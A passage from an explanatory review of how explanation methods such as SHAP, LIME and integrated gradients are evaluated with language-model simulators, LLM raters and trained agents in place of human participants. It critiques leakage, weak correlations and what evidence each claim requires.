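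Poché and colleagues ran this check only on concepts, but attributions could reveal the classes in the same way. If "wonderful" has a high value for "Class_1" in several reviews, the simulator can infer that "Class_1" means "positive". They therefore recommend including a useless explanation of this kind in every test with hidden class names. They also recommend using several simulators, unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and many texts that the classifier got wrong.

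An explanation can also help by making the task itself easier. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, asked GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. It saw each model's answer to one question, with or without an explanation, and predicted the answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions:

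| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 |

The words and sentences came from an attribution method other than SHAP. The reasoning seems to be by far the best explanation, but most of its benefit came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's answers. Hong and Roth tested each model's reasoning on the other models too, and Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

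### Ratings from a language model

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations instead of making predictions. It scored them from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and usefulness for deciding what to do. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME and three other methods, applied to models that use tabular data. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation four times, as a developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user without technical knowledge.

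To compare these ratings with human ones, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of a single prediction, whether a customer would leave a telephone company. The main comparison used four text explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE, which lists changes to the input that would alter the prediction. People and GPT-5.4 rated each explanation on eight qualities, and the resulting 32 pairs of average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69.

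This figure is weak evidence of whether people and GPT-5.4 prefer the same explanations. The correlation would be high if both rated clarity above usefulness in deciding what to do, even if they disagreed about which explanation was clearer. For individual qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in deciding what to do. These values are unreliable too, since two random rankings of four items match perfectly one time in 24. The researchers did not include LIME in the comparison. They also averaged GPT-5.4's ratings across its four roles, so they did not test whether it rates like an end user when told to act as one.

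The faithfulness ratings are particularly doubtful. GPT-5.4 rated SHAP 2.2 points higher than LIME, although it could not examine the models' calculations. The prompt named the method, so the rating may partly reflect SHAP's reputation. The ratings barely correlated (−0.13) with a test that removes the most important features and measures how much the output changes. They were closely related to the explanations' stability, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may only reflect general differences between SHAP and LIME.

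The choice of language model also matters. GPT-5.4's ratings of how understandable the explanations were overall correlated at 0.67 with those of Claude Opus 4.7 but at only 0.18 with those of Mistral Small 4. The correlation between Claude's and Mistral's ratings was about zero.

### A model trained to use highlights

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes an experiment that uses a specially trained model, called an agent, to estimate how useful explanations are to people. The experiment first appeared in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024).

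The classifiers judged whether one text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers used Kernel SHAP, attention weights or integrated gradients to choose single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases to highlight, and marked them with angle brackets and rank numbers. They then trained an agent of the same type as the classifier on the marked texts to reproduce the classifier's labels. Pairs of phrases led to the best predictions in 9 of 12 comparisons and raised the agent's F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels, by up to 7.9 points compared with training without highlights.

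Unlike ConSim's simulators, the agent also saw highlights on the test texts. Sun and colleagues argue that the highlights cannot give away the answer because they only mark words already in the text. But which words they mark depends on the classifier's prediction, so an agent trained on many highlighted texts could learn which highlighting patterns go with which label. Part of the gain may therefore come from the same leakage that affects human tests.

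Sun and colleagues justify the agent by saying that automated tests of this kind correlate strongly with human studies, but the paper they cite, *Evaluating Explanations*, is weak support. It reports moderate to high agreement between the rankings obtained with different student models, not between models and people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) says that the automated test and the human study in *Evaluating Explanations* gave significantly different results. The student models in *Evaluating Explanations* also had no explanations at test time, so even a close match with people would not validate an agent that is given explanations when tested.

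There is one hint of agreement between the results for student models and those for people. In *Evaluating Explanations*, integrated gradients was among the methods that helped student models most, and LIME was among those that helped least. People who edited hotel reviews in the experiment by Arora and colleagues also did better with integrated gradients than with LIME. But this is only one pair of methods, and neither significantly improved people's guesses about the classifier's label.

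### Numbers and colours

A simulator that receives "wonderful: +3.2" gets the sign and the exact value, whereas a person who sees the word in dark green has to estimate the value from the shade, and word length and neighbouring words can distort that estimate. The simulator also has all 20 examples available while it answers, but Hase and Bansal's participants had to rely on memory.

These differences make the simulator's task easier, but colours have benefits that a simulator cannot show. Colours can lead a moderator to the decisive sentence of a long complaint, while a language model processes the whole text anyway. A simulator's results with numbers therefore do not show whether people will succeed with colours.

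Researchers could give a model that accepts images the same coloured text that people see, but it would still have to read the colours as people do. They could test this directly against the ratings of randomly shaded words that Schuff and colleagues collected. A good substitute for those participants would overrate longer words and underrate a red full stop, so a model that read every shade correctly would fail the test.

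### The evidence each claim needs

Researchers can use these tests to support three claims, which need different evidence.

To show that a simulator ranks explanation methods as people would, an experiment must give the simulator and people explanations of the same classifier from several methods. It must also include enough people to produce a reliable ranking, and the detector experiment, with 12 people per method, had too few. In the ConSim study, three simulators produced similar rankings, but the researchers acknowledge that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

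Researchers can test whether a simulator measures the information in an explanation without recruiting people, but they need strict controls. For SHAP, they could shuffle the values among the words, use an explanation that only names the class, or take the values from another classifier that makes different mistakes. The real values should lead to better predictions than any of these controls, especially where the classifier is wrong. If they don't, the result is ambiguous, because the simulator may have failed to use information that was there.

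The most demanding claim is that a simulator can replace participants. It would have to predict the results of new human experiments, including unwelcome ones, such as people rating LIME as helpful and then predicting the detector's output less accurately. Shu and colleagues came closer to this than the studies above, because they trained their network on people's judgements and tested the resulting hints on new participants. A language model's answers about trust and working time are only forecasts of what happens in people.

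Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues do not intend their ratings to replace human evaluation, and Sun and colleagues suggest using automated tests to decide which methods to try on people. This use is more modest, but it still assumes that the methods would rank in roughly the same order in automated tests as in human studies. If they don't, researchers could discard a method that would have helped people without ever testing it on them.
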